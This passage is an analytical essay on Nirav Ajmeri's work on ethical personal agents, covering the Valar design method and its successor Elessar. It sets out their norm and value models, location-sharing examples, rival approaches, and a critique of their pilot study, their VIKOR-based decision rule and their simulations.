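# Nirav Ajmeri's position on designing ethical personal agents

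## The 2018 article and the concepts it uses

Nirav Ajmeri is a computer scientist at the University of Bristol who works on personal agents, which are programs that act for one person or recommend actions to that person. Simple examples are a phone app that decides whether an incoming call should ring aloud and an app that decides whom to tell where its user is. Such apps serve their users but also affect other people, such as those sitting near the phone or standing beside the user when a location is made public. With a small group of coauthors, Ajmeri developed the position that the agent has to take these people into account. It needs some understanding of what they expect of its user, of the circumstances they are all in, and of what each of them cares about.

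*Designing Ethical Personal Agents* (2018) gives a short statement of Ajmeri's position and proposes a method for building such agents. According to the University of Bristol's *Our Publications*, it appeared in the March-April issue of the magazine IEEE Internet Computing (volume 22, number 2, pages 16 to 22). Ajmeri, then at North Carolina State University, wrote it with Hui Guo and Munindar Singh of the same university and Pradeep Murukannaiah of the Rochester Institute of Technology. It ran in the "Natural Web Interfaces" column, which Singh edited. The article includes a small pilot study, but most of the technical detail is in the group's other papers.

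Ajmeri was a doctoral student at the time, and Singh was his adviser. According to his home page, he worked as a software engineering researcher at a Tata research centre in India from 2007 to 2012, finished his doctorate in 2019, and held a postdoctoral post at North Carolina State before moving to Bristol. He is now Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence there, and a university job advertisement from July, *Responsible AI/ML Scientist (KTP Associate)* (2026), also lists him as Senior Lecturer. His field is multiagent systems, the study of settings in which many independent parties, human or software, deal with one another. That background shapes how he thinks about ethics. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, ART-AI's *Recording of ‘Ethics in Multiagent Systems’ with Nirav Ajmeri*, he wrote, "Ethics is inherently a multiagent concern", and described it as a mixture of one party's concern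 for another and a notion of justice.

### Agents, stakeholders and values

Ajmeri and colleagues call the software they have in mind a socially intelligent personal agent, or SIPA. A SIPA understands its user's social situation, including the norms in force, and helps the user navigate it. An ethical SIPA must also understand values and act on them.

The primary user is the one person on whose behalf the agent acts. A stakeholder is the primary user or anyone else whom the agent's actions affect. The term "stakeholder" comes from an earlier paper by the same four people, Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2017), in *Arnor*, which describes the design method that the 2018 article extends. Their example is a program that sets the ringer on Alice's phone. Bob calls while Alice is in a meeting with Charlie and Dave. Alice is the primary user, but Bob, Charlie and Dave are also stakeholders,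 although none of them uses the program. The designer is supposed to improve the social experience, which is the combined experience that an agent's action gives to all its stakeholders. *Arnor* also states that each agent is loyal to its one user. The definitions don't settle how much of that loyalty remains once every stakeholder's experience counts.

Context means the circumstances of a decision: place, time, activity and companions. Ajmeri's dissertation, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, defines it more exactly for a location-sharing app, as a place together with the other people present. The context therefore changes when the user moves or when somebody joins the user. If a student is eating alone in a pizzeria and his uncle sits down at the table, the context changes, and what his phone should reveal may change too.

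In the 2018 article, a value is what is right or good according to an individual, and ethics is a system of values. Ethics therefore depends on what particular people value. An agent built on these definitions can go wrong by ignoring what its stakeholders care about, but the definitions do not allow for a mistaken value that everyone concerned shares.

Ajmeri and colleagues take their classification of values from the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, who divided them into two types in 1973. Terminal values are end-states that people want, such as security, happiness and recognition. Instrumental values are ways of behaving, or means to those ends, such as honesty, helpfulness and forgiveness. Ajmeri and colleagues say that the agent must understand terminal values, while its own actions must respect instrumental ones. They make little use of instrumental values after that. The article's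 examples concern safety, privacy and social recognition, and in none of them do they consider whether the software was honest or forgiving.

In the dissertation, Ajmeri follows Rokeach and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as mostly universal across societies, and he attributes disagreements about what to do to differences in how people rank those values. A value preference is a person's ranking or weighting of values in a given context. In an example from the 2018 article, a teenager may put privacy above safety while his parents put safety above privacy, so an app that sends them his location acts on their preference rather than his. The dissertation represents a preference as a triple of two values and a context. For Frank, a high-school student at a national science competition, the triple (recognition, privacy, olympiad) means that he prefers recognition to privacy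 there. The context matters because he may rank the two the other way round somewhere else.

### Norms and sanctions

Values belong to individuals. Norms hold between people. A norm in this work is a conditional expectation that one party, the subject, owes to another, the object, and its general form has four parts:

N(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)

The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the state of affairs the norm is about. A new instance of the norm arises each time the condition is met, so a standing promise to call home on evenings out creates a new obligation every such evening. Norms are written this way to show who is accountable to whom, for what, and when.

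The article uses three types of norm and illustrates them with the example of Aron, a young man with poor night vision, and his mother, Eevee.

In a commitment, the subject undertakes to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Aron promises to let Eevee know where he is whenever he is out in the evening:

C(Aron, Eevee, notHomeAron ∧ evening, shareAronLoc)

The sign ∧ means "and". Aron is accountable to Eevee here, and he breaks the norm if he is out in the evening and does not share his location.

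An authorization lets the subject bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Suppose Aron allows Eevee to look up his location on those same evenings:

A(Eevee, Aron, notHomeAron ∧ evening, accessAronLoc)

Eevee need not use the permission. If she does, Aron has to make sure that the lookup works, so the accountability again runs from Aron to Eevee, even though Aron is now the object. (The formula as printed puts Aron first. By the article's own definition the authorized party is the subject, so Eevee's name belongs there.)

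In a prohibition, the object forbids the subject to bring about the consequent. Aron forbids Eevee to pass his location on to anyone else:

P(Eevee, Aron, ⊤, shareAronLoc)

The sign ⊤ stands for a condition that is always true, so this norm always applies. Eevee is accountable to Aron, and she keeps the norm as long as the consequent stays false. In the commitment, the label shareAronLoc stands for Aron sharing his location with his mother, but here it stands for his mother sharing it with others.

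Singh (2013) developed the notation in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* for a thirty-year, $400 million ocean research project in which laboratories, teachers and members of the public shared instruments that no single body owned. His version had a fifth part, the organization within which the norm arises, and two further types of norm, a sanction and a power, which is the ability to change the norms between two or more parties. The 2018 article drops the organization and the power, which makes sense for a family and a phone. It keeps Singh's more important assumption that every party is autonomous and so might break any norm. Singh wanted a description of proper conduct that would still be usable after a breach. An agent designed on this assumption can weigh whether to follow a norm, which a program with hard-coded rules cannot do.

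The consequences of breaking a norm depend on how others react. Ajmeri and colleagues define a sanction as an action, positive or negative, that one party takes toward another because the other kept or broke a norm. Singh's 2013 sanctions were punishments, such as a poor rating or expulsion from a group. The later ones are mostly minor, everyday reactions. In the ringer example, people scowl at someone whose phone rings in a meeting. In the dissertation, Frank's mother thanks him for keeping her informed, and his uncle might scold him for a public post that names them both.

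### How norms, goals and values differ

Ajmeri distinguishes norms from values, which are easy to confuse because keeping a promise and caring about safety often lead to the same act. Following Dechesne and colleagues, he holds that norms require people to do or not do certain things, while values give them reasons to do those things or not. Aron's commitment requires him to share his location, and the commitment is worth having because of safety. A norm also involves a second party who can complain, which a value does not. In any one instance a norm is either kept or broken, whereas an action can promote or demote a value to different degrees. When two norms conflict, the agent can't choose between them on the basis of the norms alone. It has a basis for choosing if it also knows which values underlie each norm and how much the people involved care about those values.

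Goals are also distinct from values. A goal is a state of the world that a stakeholder prefers and that the agent can try to bring about. In the dissertation's location-sharing app, the user's goal is to stay connected with friends and family. Posting a location to everyone and sending it only to friends may serve that goal equally well but affect privacy quite differently. Values are the basis for choosing between actions that serve the same goal. They can also settle which goal to pursue when two conflict, as when Alice wants to be reachable but also wants not to disturb her colleagues.

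This second distinction is less clear than the first, because Rokeach's terminal values are desired end-states and the dissertation at one point describes values as "broad motivational goals". Goals are largely just narrower than values. An app can achieve a particular goal this evening, whereas a value such as security always needs further attention. The distinction is still useful in practice because, as Ajmeri and colleagues pointed out in the *Arnor* paper, a secondary stakeholder (someone other than the primary user) may have no goal at all in relation to the software. For example, a stranger in the background of a tagged photograph wants nothing from the app, but the stranger's privacy is at stake, and a designer who wrote down only goals could leave that person out.

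### Valar's four steps

Valar, the design method in the 2018 article, is a procedure for a human developer, who works through four kinds of modelling before the agent runs. The article describes each kind in only two to four sentences, but the *Arnor* paper has a fuller list of tasks for the steps the two methods share. The article's sample application is Pikachu, an app that can share its user's place, companions and activity with no one, with particular people, or with the public.

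The developer first models the stakeholders by listing the people involved, their goals, and the actions open to the app. For Pikachu, the people would be Aron, the primary user, then Eevee, then whoever is out with Aron. Their goals would include staying in touch, and the app's possible actions would range from sharing with nobody to sharing with everybody. Ajmeri and colleagues advise replacing named people with roles at this step, such as friend, coworker or stranger nearby, because the finished app will affect people the developer has never heard of.

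The developer next lists the contexts in which stakeholders meet, describing each by features such as the place, the time and who is present, and notes which goals matter in each one. A night hike and a conference talk, for example, need separate entries. The *Arnor* task list adds that the developer should mark goals that conflict in a given context, because the app will have to decide between them.

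In the third step, social modelling, the developer records the norms attached to the goals and actions, along with the sanctions that might follow. These include Aron's commitment to Eevee and her likely annoyance if he fails to keep it. If some of Aron's companions forbid public posts about where they are, the developer records a prohibition with Aron as its subject. Under the older method, the developer also looked for conflicting norms and recorded which should take priority in each context, so the ranking depended on the developer's judgment alone.

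Valar adds the fourth step, value modelling, which provides a basis for this. The developer identifies the relevant values, records each stakeholder's preferences among them, and notes which values each action promotes and demotes. The entry for the action "share with family" would be "promotes safety, demotes privacy".

Much depends on that last step, which is also the hardest to carry out. Ajmeri and colleagues cite Riedl and Harrison, who argued that developers cannot easily list every relevant value in advance and proposed that agents learn values from stories instead. They also cite Borning and Muller, who warned that values may differ widely across cultures and contexts. A developer in one country who fills in the preferences of parents and teenagers in another is guessing, and Valar has no procedure for checking the guess.

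### The finished agent

The developer's specifications go into three models inside the agent. The stakeholder model contains the stakeholders' goals and values, which come from the first and fourth steps. The world model contains the current context and the available actions, along with each action's preconditions and effects. The social model contains the norms in force and the sanctions attached to them.

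A decision module reads all three. As Ajmeri describes it, each time the agent has to choose, it uses its sensors to work out its context and predicts the state of the world that each possible action would lead to. It then looks up the value preferences of the stakeholders present and estimates the social experience that each action would give them. It picks an action based on this information, the applicable norms and the stakeholders' goals. In the 2018 article, the aim is to find the action most compatible with the stakeholders' value preferences and the applicable norms, and a weighted sum is used to calculate how well an action fits the value preferences. Depending on the application, the agent then performs the action or recommends it to the user, who can reject it.

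## Why an agent must consider more than its user and the rules

Ajmeri and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, but it has four premises:

1. One action can promote one value and demote another.
2. People rank values differently, and the same person may rank them differently in another context.
3. A personal agent's actions affect people other than its user.
4. Norms can conflict, so an agent that only follows norms will sometimes have no answer.

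They conclude that an ethical agent has to reason about norms, about context, and about the values of everyone its actions affect.

An example of the first premise in Ajmeri's dissertation is an urgent phone call during a meeting. Answering it promotes the caller's safety but reduces the privacy of the people in the room. Ajmeri thinks the phone should ring, but a program built only to protect privacy would silence it.

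A later survey of students provides some evidence for the second premise. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) asked them who should see their location in various situations. One respondent wanted to share it with everyone when hiking alone at night, but with nobody when alone in a bar with a fake ID, so a single privacy setting would be wrong in one of the two situations.

The third premise is plainly true of location sharing, because a post that names a user's companions reveals where they are too.

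Fourth, two norms may require incompatible actions, and Ajmeri and colleagues use people's values to choose between them. *Elessar* adds that a norm may conflict with the user's own values, and that the people involved may want different actions because their value preferences differ.

These four premises are hard to dispute, but they are all factual, and the conclusion is about what an agent ought to do. Someone could accept them and still hold that a personal agent should serve only its user, much as a lawyer serves a client. Such an agent would study other people's norms and values only to predict their reactions. The argument needs a further premise to rule this out, namely that the people an agent affects deserve consideration for their own sake. Ajmeri and colleagues treat this premise as part of what ethics means, writing in *Elessar* that ethics "inherently involves looking beyond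 one's self-interest".

### The four cases

The 2018 article describes four cases about Aron and his location-sharing app, Pikachu. In all four, Aron is bound by his promise to keep his mother, Eevee, informed of his whereabouts.

One evening Aron meets a friend at a pub called The Flying Saucer. Ajmeri and colleagues consider only one action, telling Eevee that he is there with a friend. Pikachu does this because it keeps the promise and promotes safety, which Aron values. They don't consider what the friend would want or Aron's privacy, although they say earlier in the article that sharing a location with family demotes privacy.

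Next, Aron is at a scientific conference in Stockholm, where he cares about social recognition as well as safety. Pikachu can tell only Eevee or tell the public. Either action keeps the promise and promotes safety, but telling the public also promotes recognition, so Pikachu does that.

In the third case, Aron's academic adviser, Dr. Drampa, is at the same conference. He values privacy and forbids his students to share their location publicly when they are with him. A public post would keep the promise to Eevee and promote Aron's safety and recognition, but it would break the prohibition and demote Dr. Drampa's privacy. Telling only Eevee keeps the promise, obeys the prohibition and preserves Dr. Drampa's privacy, although Aron gains no recognition. Pikachu tells only Eevee because Aron fears the sanctions for breaking the prohibition more than he wants recognition.

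Finally, Aron goes on a midnight hike at Pilot Mountain with Chansey, who also values privacy and forbids public sharing. Aron prefers safety to privacy in this context. Sharing with everyone would keep the promise to Eevee but break Chansey's prohibition. Pikachu instead shares with all of Aron's friends, who include Eevee, which satisfies both norms. Ajmeri and colleagues also judge this option safer and less intrusive on privacy than sharing with everyone.

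The norms do not conflict in any of these cases. Where there are two norms, one of the available actions satisfies both. The cases therefore don't illustrate the fourth premise, although the Stockholm case illustrates a similar point, that when a norm permits several actions, the agent needs values to choose between them.

On the hike, even Aron's preference for safety over privacy does not affect the choice, because sharing with friends is better for both than sharing with everyone. The preference would matter if Pikachu compared sharing with friends to telling only Eevee, which would also satisfy both norms and protect privacy better. Ajmeri and colleagues do not list that option.

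The norms in the third case would conflict if Dr. Drampa forbade his students to tell anyone where they were. Aron would then have to break either his promise or the prohibition, and Pikachu could not determine which from the norms alone. If Pikachu knew that the promise serves safety and the prohibition serves privacy, it could consider how dangerous Aron's evening was likely to be and how much Dr. Drampa would mind Aron's mother knowing.

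### Whether other people's values count in themselves

Dr. Drampa's privacy influences the decision through the consequences Aron might face for violating it. If Dr. Drampa would never see the post, or were a fellow student with no power over Aron, the stated reason for restraint would weaken or disappear, although the intrusion would be the same. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest that agents might explain their reasoning to other people's agents to avoid sanctions. If only sanctions mattered, a good excuse would work as well for Aron as restraint.

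Chansey does slightly better, because Pikachu keeps the prohibition and Ajmeri and colleagues mention the smaller intrusion on privacy as a point in favour of sharing with friends. But they mention only Aron's ranking of safety against privacy. Chansey may well rank them the other way round, and they do not say what difference that would make.

So the cases support the claim that an agent must know about other people's norms and values, which even a purely self-interested user would want. They give much less support to the claim that those values matter independently of the user's interests. The article's general description of the method does imply this second claim, since the agent is supposed to find the action most compatible with its stakeholders' preferences. The abstract of a conference poster from the same year is similarly ambiguous. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018, *Poster*) write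 of both aligning an agent's actions with its user's preferred values and giving all stakeholders a satisfying experience, but they don't say what happens when these goals conflict.

The later examples fit the conclusion better. In Ajmeri's dissertation, Frank is having pizza with his uncle Harold, an intelligence analyst who values privacy. The app tells only Frank's mother where they are, because it puts Harold's privacy above Frank's pleasure and recognition. The calculation includes Harold's privacy directly and gives it more weight than any other value. Harold might also scold Frank for a public post, but the dissertation doesn't give that as the reason for the app's choice. *Elessar* has a similar case set in Times Square, and Ajmeri and colleagues again give Harold's privacy the largest weight.

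### Three rival views

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, would rely on experts instead of the people involved. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they proposed that machines follow principles drawn from a consensus of ethicists. The ethicists judge particular cases, and a program infers a general principle from their judgments.

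The Andersons' example is a car that can take control from its driver. Each option gets a whole-number score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty, such as preventing collisions or respecting the driver's autonomy. The car should take over from a driver who keeps drifting out of the lane, but not from one who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The Andersons used six such cases to derive a rule that fits all six and gives provisional answers in new ones. They expect ethicists to agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another, and they say machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

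Ajmeri responds mainly by pointing out that his agents instead aggregate their users' value preferences. One could add that ethicists may agree about the drive to the hospital, but they have no special knowledge of whether Aron cares more about recognition than privacy in Stockholm. It's also hard for a location-sharing app to abstain, because if Pikachu shares nothing, Aron breaks his promise to his mother. One advantage of the Andersons' method is that an action does not become acceptable merely because the people involved want it.

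A second alternative is to reason from values without modelling norms. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues describe a care robot that chooses a meal for an elderly person. The user most wants pizza, a frozen meal is the healthiest choice, and toast is cheap and sustainable but not nutritious. Each plan has scores for its effects on the user's desires, health, wealth and concern for sustainability. A value's importance depends on its relevance to the decision and how far its current satisfaction is below a target, so health matters more after a period of neglect. The robot compares plans by the weighted sum of their scores. Cranefield and colleagues accept that people base many decisions on norms, but point out that people often choose those norms because of their values.

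Ajmeri replies that an agent with no model of norms could decide correctly only if it understood human values completely, and that this is hard to achieve. The reply is a good one, because Dr. Drampa's prohibition means Pikachu can identify what not to post without any information about why he wants privacy. But norms only reduce the knowledge an agent needs, since on Ajmeri's own account it must use values to decide when norms conflict. The two models were also built for different situations, since the robot's calculation covers one person's values and norms matter most when somebody else has a claim on the user.

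The closest rival to Ajmeri's view comes from Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil, who argued in 2017 that agents should reason about the values that norms serve, so they can tell when to break a norm. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park protects the people there, but someone who has a heart attack there needs an ambulance. An agent that knows the ban is meant to protect people can work out that letting the ambulance in serves the same purpose.

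Ajmeri objects that Bench-Capon and Modgil consider only the circumstances in which an agent should violate norms. He thinks an agent should also resolve conflicts among norms, using the stakeholders' values and the social context. The objection is not quite fair, because Bench-Capon and Modgil also use values to explain why societies have the norms they do and why agents should usually comply. The more important difference is that Bench-Capon and Modgil look for a ranking of values that is acceptable to the society, suggesting court decisions and moral stories as sources, while Ajmeri uses the rankings of the particular people affected.

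### When people's preferences are wrong

An agent that uses those people's rankings is only as good as the rankings. Suppose a family believes its adult daughter should report all her movements to her brothers, and she has been brought up to agree. An agent designed with Valar would find no conflict of norms or values, and so would send the reports.

Ajmeri has since made a version of this objection himself. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) argue that methods based on people's preferences or existing behaviour risk deriving an "ought" from an "is". Something is not right just because people prefer it, and agents that learn from unethical norms may spread them further. The criticism also applies to Valar, because it uses people's own preferences as its standard.

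They propose solving this with principles from moral philosophy. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, had already argued that such principles are needed to resolve dilemmas in which stakeholders' value preferences differ or norms conflict. A principle of fairness could stop an agent from sacrificing one person to please the others. But it would not help the daughter if the agent still judged her well-being by her stated preferences. Woodgate and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulation of software agents gathering berries by calculating each agent's well-being from its health and its supply of berries. A location-sharing app has no comparable measure of what is good for its user.

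### The pilot study

To test one part of their position, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 24 graduate and nine undergraduate computer science students. They asked the students to imagine being in one of eight places, at a given time of day, either alone or with a colleague, a family member, a friend or a crowd. The students chose who should see their location (no one, companions, common friends or everyone) and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. They completed two surveys, and only the second showed which values each choice would promote or demote.

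The table gives the p-values for the differences between the two surveys. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Description given | Imagined place | p-value, confidence | p-value, sharing choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Night hike | 0.02 | <0.01 |
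| Unsafe | Hurricane | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Not sensitive | Graduation | <0.01 | 0.07 |
| Not sensitive | Conference talk | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Safe | Airport | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Safe | Library | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sensitive | Rehab centre | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Sensitive | Bar, with a fake ID | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The students' sharing choices changed significantly in two situations, the night hike and the hurricane, where they generally preferred safety to privacy. Their confidence rose significantly in both, and also at the graduation ceremony. Neither measure changed significantly for the bar or the rehab centre, the two situations where disclosure might harm the students or their companions. The students may already have known what they wanted there.

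The design makes even the significant results hard to interpret. In *Ethics, Values, and Personal Agents*, a poster about the same study, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues call the survey without values the control and the survey with values the treatment. But every student took the control survey first, so the changes could have come from thinking about the same situations a second time. Ajmeri kept this order in a later survey of 58 students and described the first round as a way to immerse them in the scenarios. If the first round does immerse them, that alone could affect their later answers. A comparison group that took the survey without values twice would have separated the effect of considering values from the effect of repetition.

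Another problem is that Ajmeri and colleagues ran 16 statistical tests and reported no correction for the number. At a threshold of 0.05, 16 tests would produce about one false positive on average even if the information about values had no effect. They found five significant results, so chance alone probably doesn't explain all of them, but it could explain some. A simple correction would divide the threshold by 16, to about 0.003. Neither hurricane result would pass, nor would the change in confidence on the hike. The other two results are reported only as below 0.01, so they might or might not pass.

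They also used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is meant for two independent groups, although the same students answered both surveys. A paired test, such as the signed-rank test, would have been suitable. If each student's two answers tended to be similar, this mistake would be more likely to hide real differences than to produce false ones.

The larger limitation is that the study did not include an agent. Ajmeri and colleagues call it a conjecture that agents aware of people's value preferences will choose ethical actions and give stakeholders a good social experience. They also acknowledge that their sample was small and biased and that the students did not interact with a production agent. The companions in the study were imaginary, so nobody could say what they wanted or how a post would affect them. The study examined how users choose for themselves when someone points out the values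 at stake, but it did not test the more controversial claim that an agent should give weight to other people's values.

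## How the agent weighs conflicting values

An agent that gives weight to other people's values needs a rule for combining them with its user's. The 2018 article uses a weighted sum. For each social context, the agent stores a set of numbers for every stakeholder, one per value, and a higher number means that the value matters more to that person. The agent multiplies each weight by the extent to which an action promotes the value, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the largest total. Ajmeri and colleagues describe this only in words, but it amounts to:

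G(a) = Σ w(p, v) × g(p, v, a)

Here w(p, v) is the weight that person p gives to value v, and g(p, v, a) is how much action a promotes v for p (negative if the action demotes it). The article doesn't specify how to combine different people's gains, but the natural reading is to add them.

If the agent adds up everyone's gains and losses, one person's strong preference can outweigh another's mild one, but the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. For example, five people at a party might each gain 2 from a public post about it, while a sixth, who is hiding from a former partner, would lose 9. The total is +1, so the agent would publish the post.

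### Why Elessar replaced the sum

In Elessar, the 2020 successor to Valar, Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish legitimate actions from just ones. An action is legitimate if it complies with the norms in force. They consider this a weak standard, because an action can comply with every norm and still not be just. For justice, they use the political philosopher John Rawls's maximin rule, which favours the option whose worst-off person fares best. They contrast it with utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total benefit and may treat a few people unfairly to achieve it.

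Elessar adapts VIKOR, an existing method for ranking options on several criteria, rather than applying maximin directly. VIKOR balances the total loss against the largest single loss. Each criterion is one value of one person, so Frank's privacy and Harold's privacy are separate criteria. The agent estimates a utility f(v, a), the extent to which action a promotes value v. Norms affect the calculation only through this estimate, which reflects whether the action complies with them and what sanctions might follow. Elessar does not enforce compliance, so strong enough preferences can outweigh a norm. People weight their values by rating them on a fixed scale.

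The agent then finds the best and worst utility that any available action gives for each value, and works out how much each action loses:

L(v, a) = w(v) × (best(v) − f(v, a)) / (best(v) − worst(v))

The loss is zero for the action that serves the value best and equals the full weight for the action that serves it worst. If all the actions serve a value equally well, its loss is zero throughout. Three scores follow, and lower is better for each:

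S(a) = the sum of L(v, a) over all values

R(a) = the largest single L(v, a)

Q(a) = k × (S(a) − Smin) / (Smax − Smin) + (1 − k) × (R(a) − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

Smin and Smax are the lowest and highest S among the available actions, and likewise for R. The number k sets the balance, from 0, where only the largest single loss counts, to 1, where only the total loss counts.

The agent chooses the action with the lowest Q if the next-lowest Q is higher by at least a threshold h, or if that action also has the lowest S and R. Otherwise, the agent may choose any action whose Q is within h of the lowest. Ajmeri and colleagues describe h as reflecting the user's attitude to risk.

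### The Times Square example

Frank, the high-school student, meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. He has promised his mother, Grace, to keep her informed of where he is, and Harold has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly. The app can share Frank's location with everyone, with the friends he and Harold have in common, or with only Grace. The table shows the utilities that Ajmeri and colleagues assign, with the resulting loss in brackets.

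| Value | Weight | Everyone | Common friends | Grace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure | 2 | 1.0 (0) | 0.5 (1) | 0 (2) |
| Frank's recognition | 2 | 1.0 (0) | 0.5 (1) | 0 (2) |
| Frank's security | 1 | 0.5 (0.5) | 1.0 (0) | 0 (1) |
| Frank's privacy | 1 | 0.5 (0) | 0.5 (0) | 0.5 (0) |
| Harold's privacy | 4 | 0 (4) | 0 (4) | 1.5 (0) |
| Harold's pleasure, recognition and security | 1 each | 0.5 each (0) | 0.5 each (0) | 0.5 each (0) |
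| S, total loss | | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| R, largest single loss | | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Q at k = 0.5 | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Telling everyone has the smallest total loss, but it includes the largest possible loss to Harold's privacy. Telling only Grace has a slightly larger total loss, but it is spread over three of Frank's values, with no single loss above 2. The Q for telling only Grace is 0.5 × (5 − 4.5)/(6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.17, so the app tells only Grace.

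This result depends on k and on the threshold h. Q is 1 − k for telling everyone and k/3 for telling only Grace, so telling everyone ranks first once k exceeds 0.75. At k = 0.5, telling only Grace leads by just a third and does not have the lowest S. If h were larger than a third, the app could therefore choose either option, including the public post that Harold has forbidden. Ajmeri and colleagues do not give a value of h for the example.

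The result also depends on an option that nobody would choose. If the developer leaves out sharing with common friends, which has the worst Q of the three, the best available utility for Frank's security falls to 0.5. S becomes 4 for telling everyone and 5 for telling only Grace, while R stays at 4 and 2. Both options then have a Q of 0.5, so the app has no reason to protect Harold. The difference in S between these two options was relatively small when the third was included, but it now counts for as much as the difference in R. This weakness is practical as well as mathematical, because the developer draws up the list of actions in Valar and its successors.

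The pizzeria example in Ajmeri's dissertation, where the method is called Yumbo, is less finely balanced. There Harold's privacy has a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. Telling only Grace has the lowest total loss (3, against 3.5 and 4) as well as the lowest single loss (1, against 3 and 3), so it wins at any k. (The dissertation's table misprints two of the totals as 0.3 and 0.4.)

### Whether the rule follows Rawls

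Ajmeri and colleagues say that Q conforms to Rawls's maximin doctrine. But R compares single values instead of comparing people the way maximin does, so it does not show when a person with several moderate losses is worse off overall than one with a single large loss.

Their Times Square example shows the difference. The next table multiplies each utility in that example by its weight and adds up the results for each person, a calculation that they do not make.

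| Option | Frank | Harold | Total | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Common friends | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Grace only | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

Under maximin, the app should not tell only Grace, because that leaves Frank with a utility of 0.5, while the worse-off person has 1.5 under either of the other options. Telling only Grace is also the worst option when losses are compared instead of utilities. Frank's losses then add up to 5 and Harold's to 0. Under the other two options, Frank's losses add up to 0.5 and 2, and Harold's to 4 in both cases. The largest loss to any one person is therefore 5 if the app tells only Grace and 4 under either of the other options.

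These comparisons assume that Frank's and Harold's numbers measure the same thing, which is doubtful when each person rates his own values. But R depends on the same assumption, because it compares Harold's loss of 4 with Frank's loss of 2. The calculation also depends on an odd entry that gives Frank no security when only his mother knows where he is, although the 2018 article treats telling one's family as a standard way of promoting safety. If that entry were 1.0, Frank would have 1.5 under Grace only, and all three options would tie under maximin.

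One could still defend the app's choice by arguing that Harold's privacy is more important than a teenager's fun. That judgment about which interests deserve protection may be a good one, but it is different from giving priority to the worst-off person.

In the table, the plain weighted total is also highest for telling only Grace, so the 2018 rule would have made the same choice. The example therefore does not illustrate the problem that Elessar was supposed to solve. S ranks the options differently from the plain total because it divides each loss by the range of utilities for that value, which cuts Harold's loss of privacy from 6 to 4. Ajmeri and colleagues write that minimizing S maximizes total utility, but in their example it does not.

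### The simulations

To test Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues simulated a society of 580 agents, ten for each of the 58 students they had surveyed about location sharing. The students had also said how comfortable they were with sharing personal information. The simulated users moved at random among the eight places from the 2018 pilot study, and any two users were family, friends, co-workers or strangers. At each step, an agent chose among the same four sharing options as in the pilot study. The researchers ran each simulation three times, for 2,000 steps each time.

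Ajmeri and colleagues compared four strategies for choosing a policy: using VIKOR, as Elessar did, following the primary user's preference, choosing the most restrictive policy, and choosing the policy most people present preferred. The table gives the results for a society with the same mix of privacy attitudes as the students. Fairness is the reciprocal of the gap between the best-off and worst-off users' accumulated experience over a period, so a higher number means a smaller gap.

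| Strategy | Mean experience | Best individual | Worst individual | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar improves mean experience by only about 2 percent over majority choice. It improves the worst individual experience much more, from −1.138 under the best of the other strategies to −0.568. The most restrictive policy gave both the lowest mean and the worst individual experience, so staying silent is not a safe default in this society, where some users want others to know where they are.

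Ajmeri and colleagues also simulated societies in which most users were cautious, conscientious or casual about privacy. Elessar had the best worst-case experience and the highest fairness in all three. It also had the highest mean experience in the cautious and conscientious societies, but majority choice was slightly ahead in the casual society, at 1.387 against 1.383. In his dissertation, Ajmeri had found the same pattern for worst-case experience and fairness, but majority choice had the higher mean in the cautious society, at 1.551 against 1.535. The two versions score experience differently, with the worst individual scores all positive in the dissertation and all negative in the later paper. Which strategy has the higher mean therefore seems to depend on details of the scoring, but the benefit to the worst-off holds in both versions.

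The researchers preset the utilities to reflect each student's preferences, with the highest utility for the student's preferred policy and less for policies further from it. Elessar's agents chose using these preferences, and the simulation scored their choices with the preset utilities. In this setting, where the agent knows everyone's preferences, a rule designed to limit large losses did limit them. The results do not show that the people affected would be more satisfied, or that an agent could find out what a companion wants.

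The evaluation also omits the most useful comparison, with the 2018 weighted sum, which is not one of the four strategies. Ajmeri and colleagues say that majority choice corresponds to maximizing utility, but a vote ignores how strongly people feel. A rule that maximized the summed utility of the people in an interaction would, by definition, score at least as high as Elessar on that sum. Testing such a rule against Elessar would have shown how much protecting the worst-off reduces total utility.

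### Rankings instead of numbers

All of these calculations need numbers, but people more naturally say that they care about one thing more than another. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, argue that converting such rankings into numbers risks error and bias. They criticize their own earlier method, which gave each value a utility and added up the utilities of the norms that supported it.

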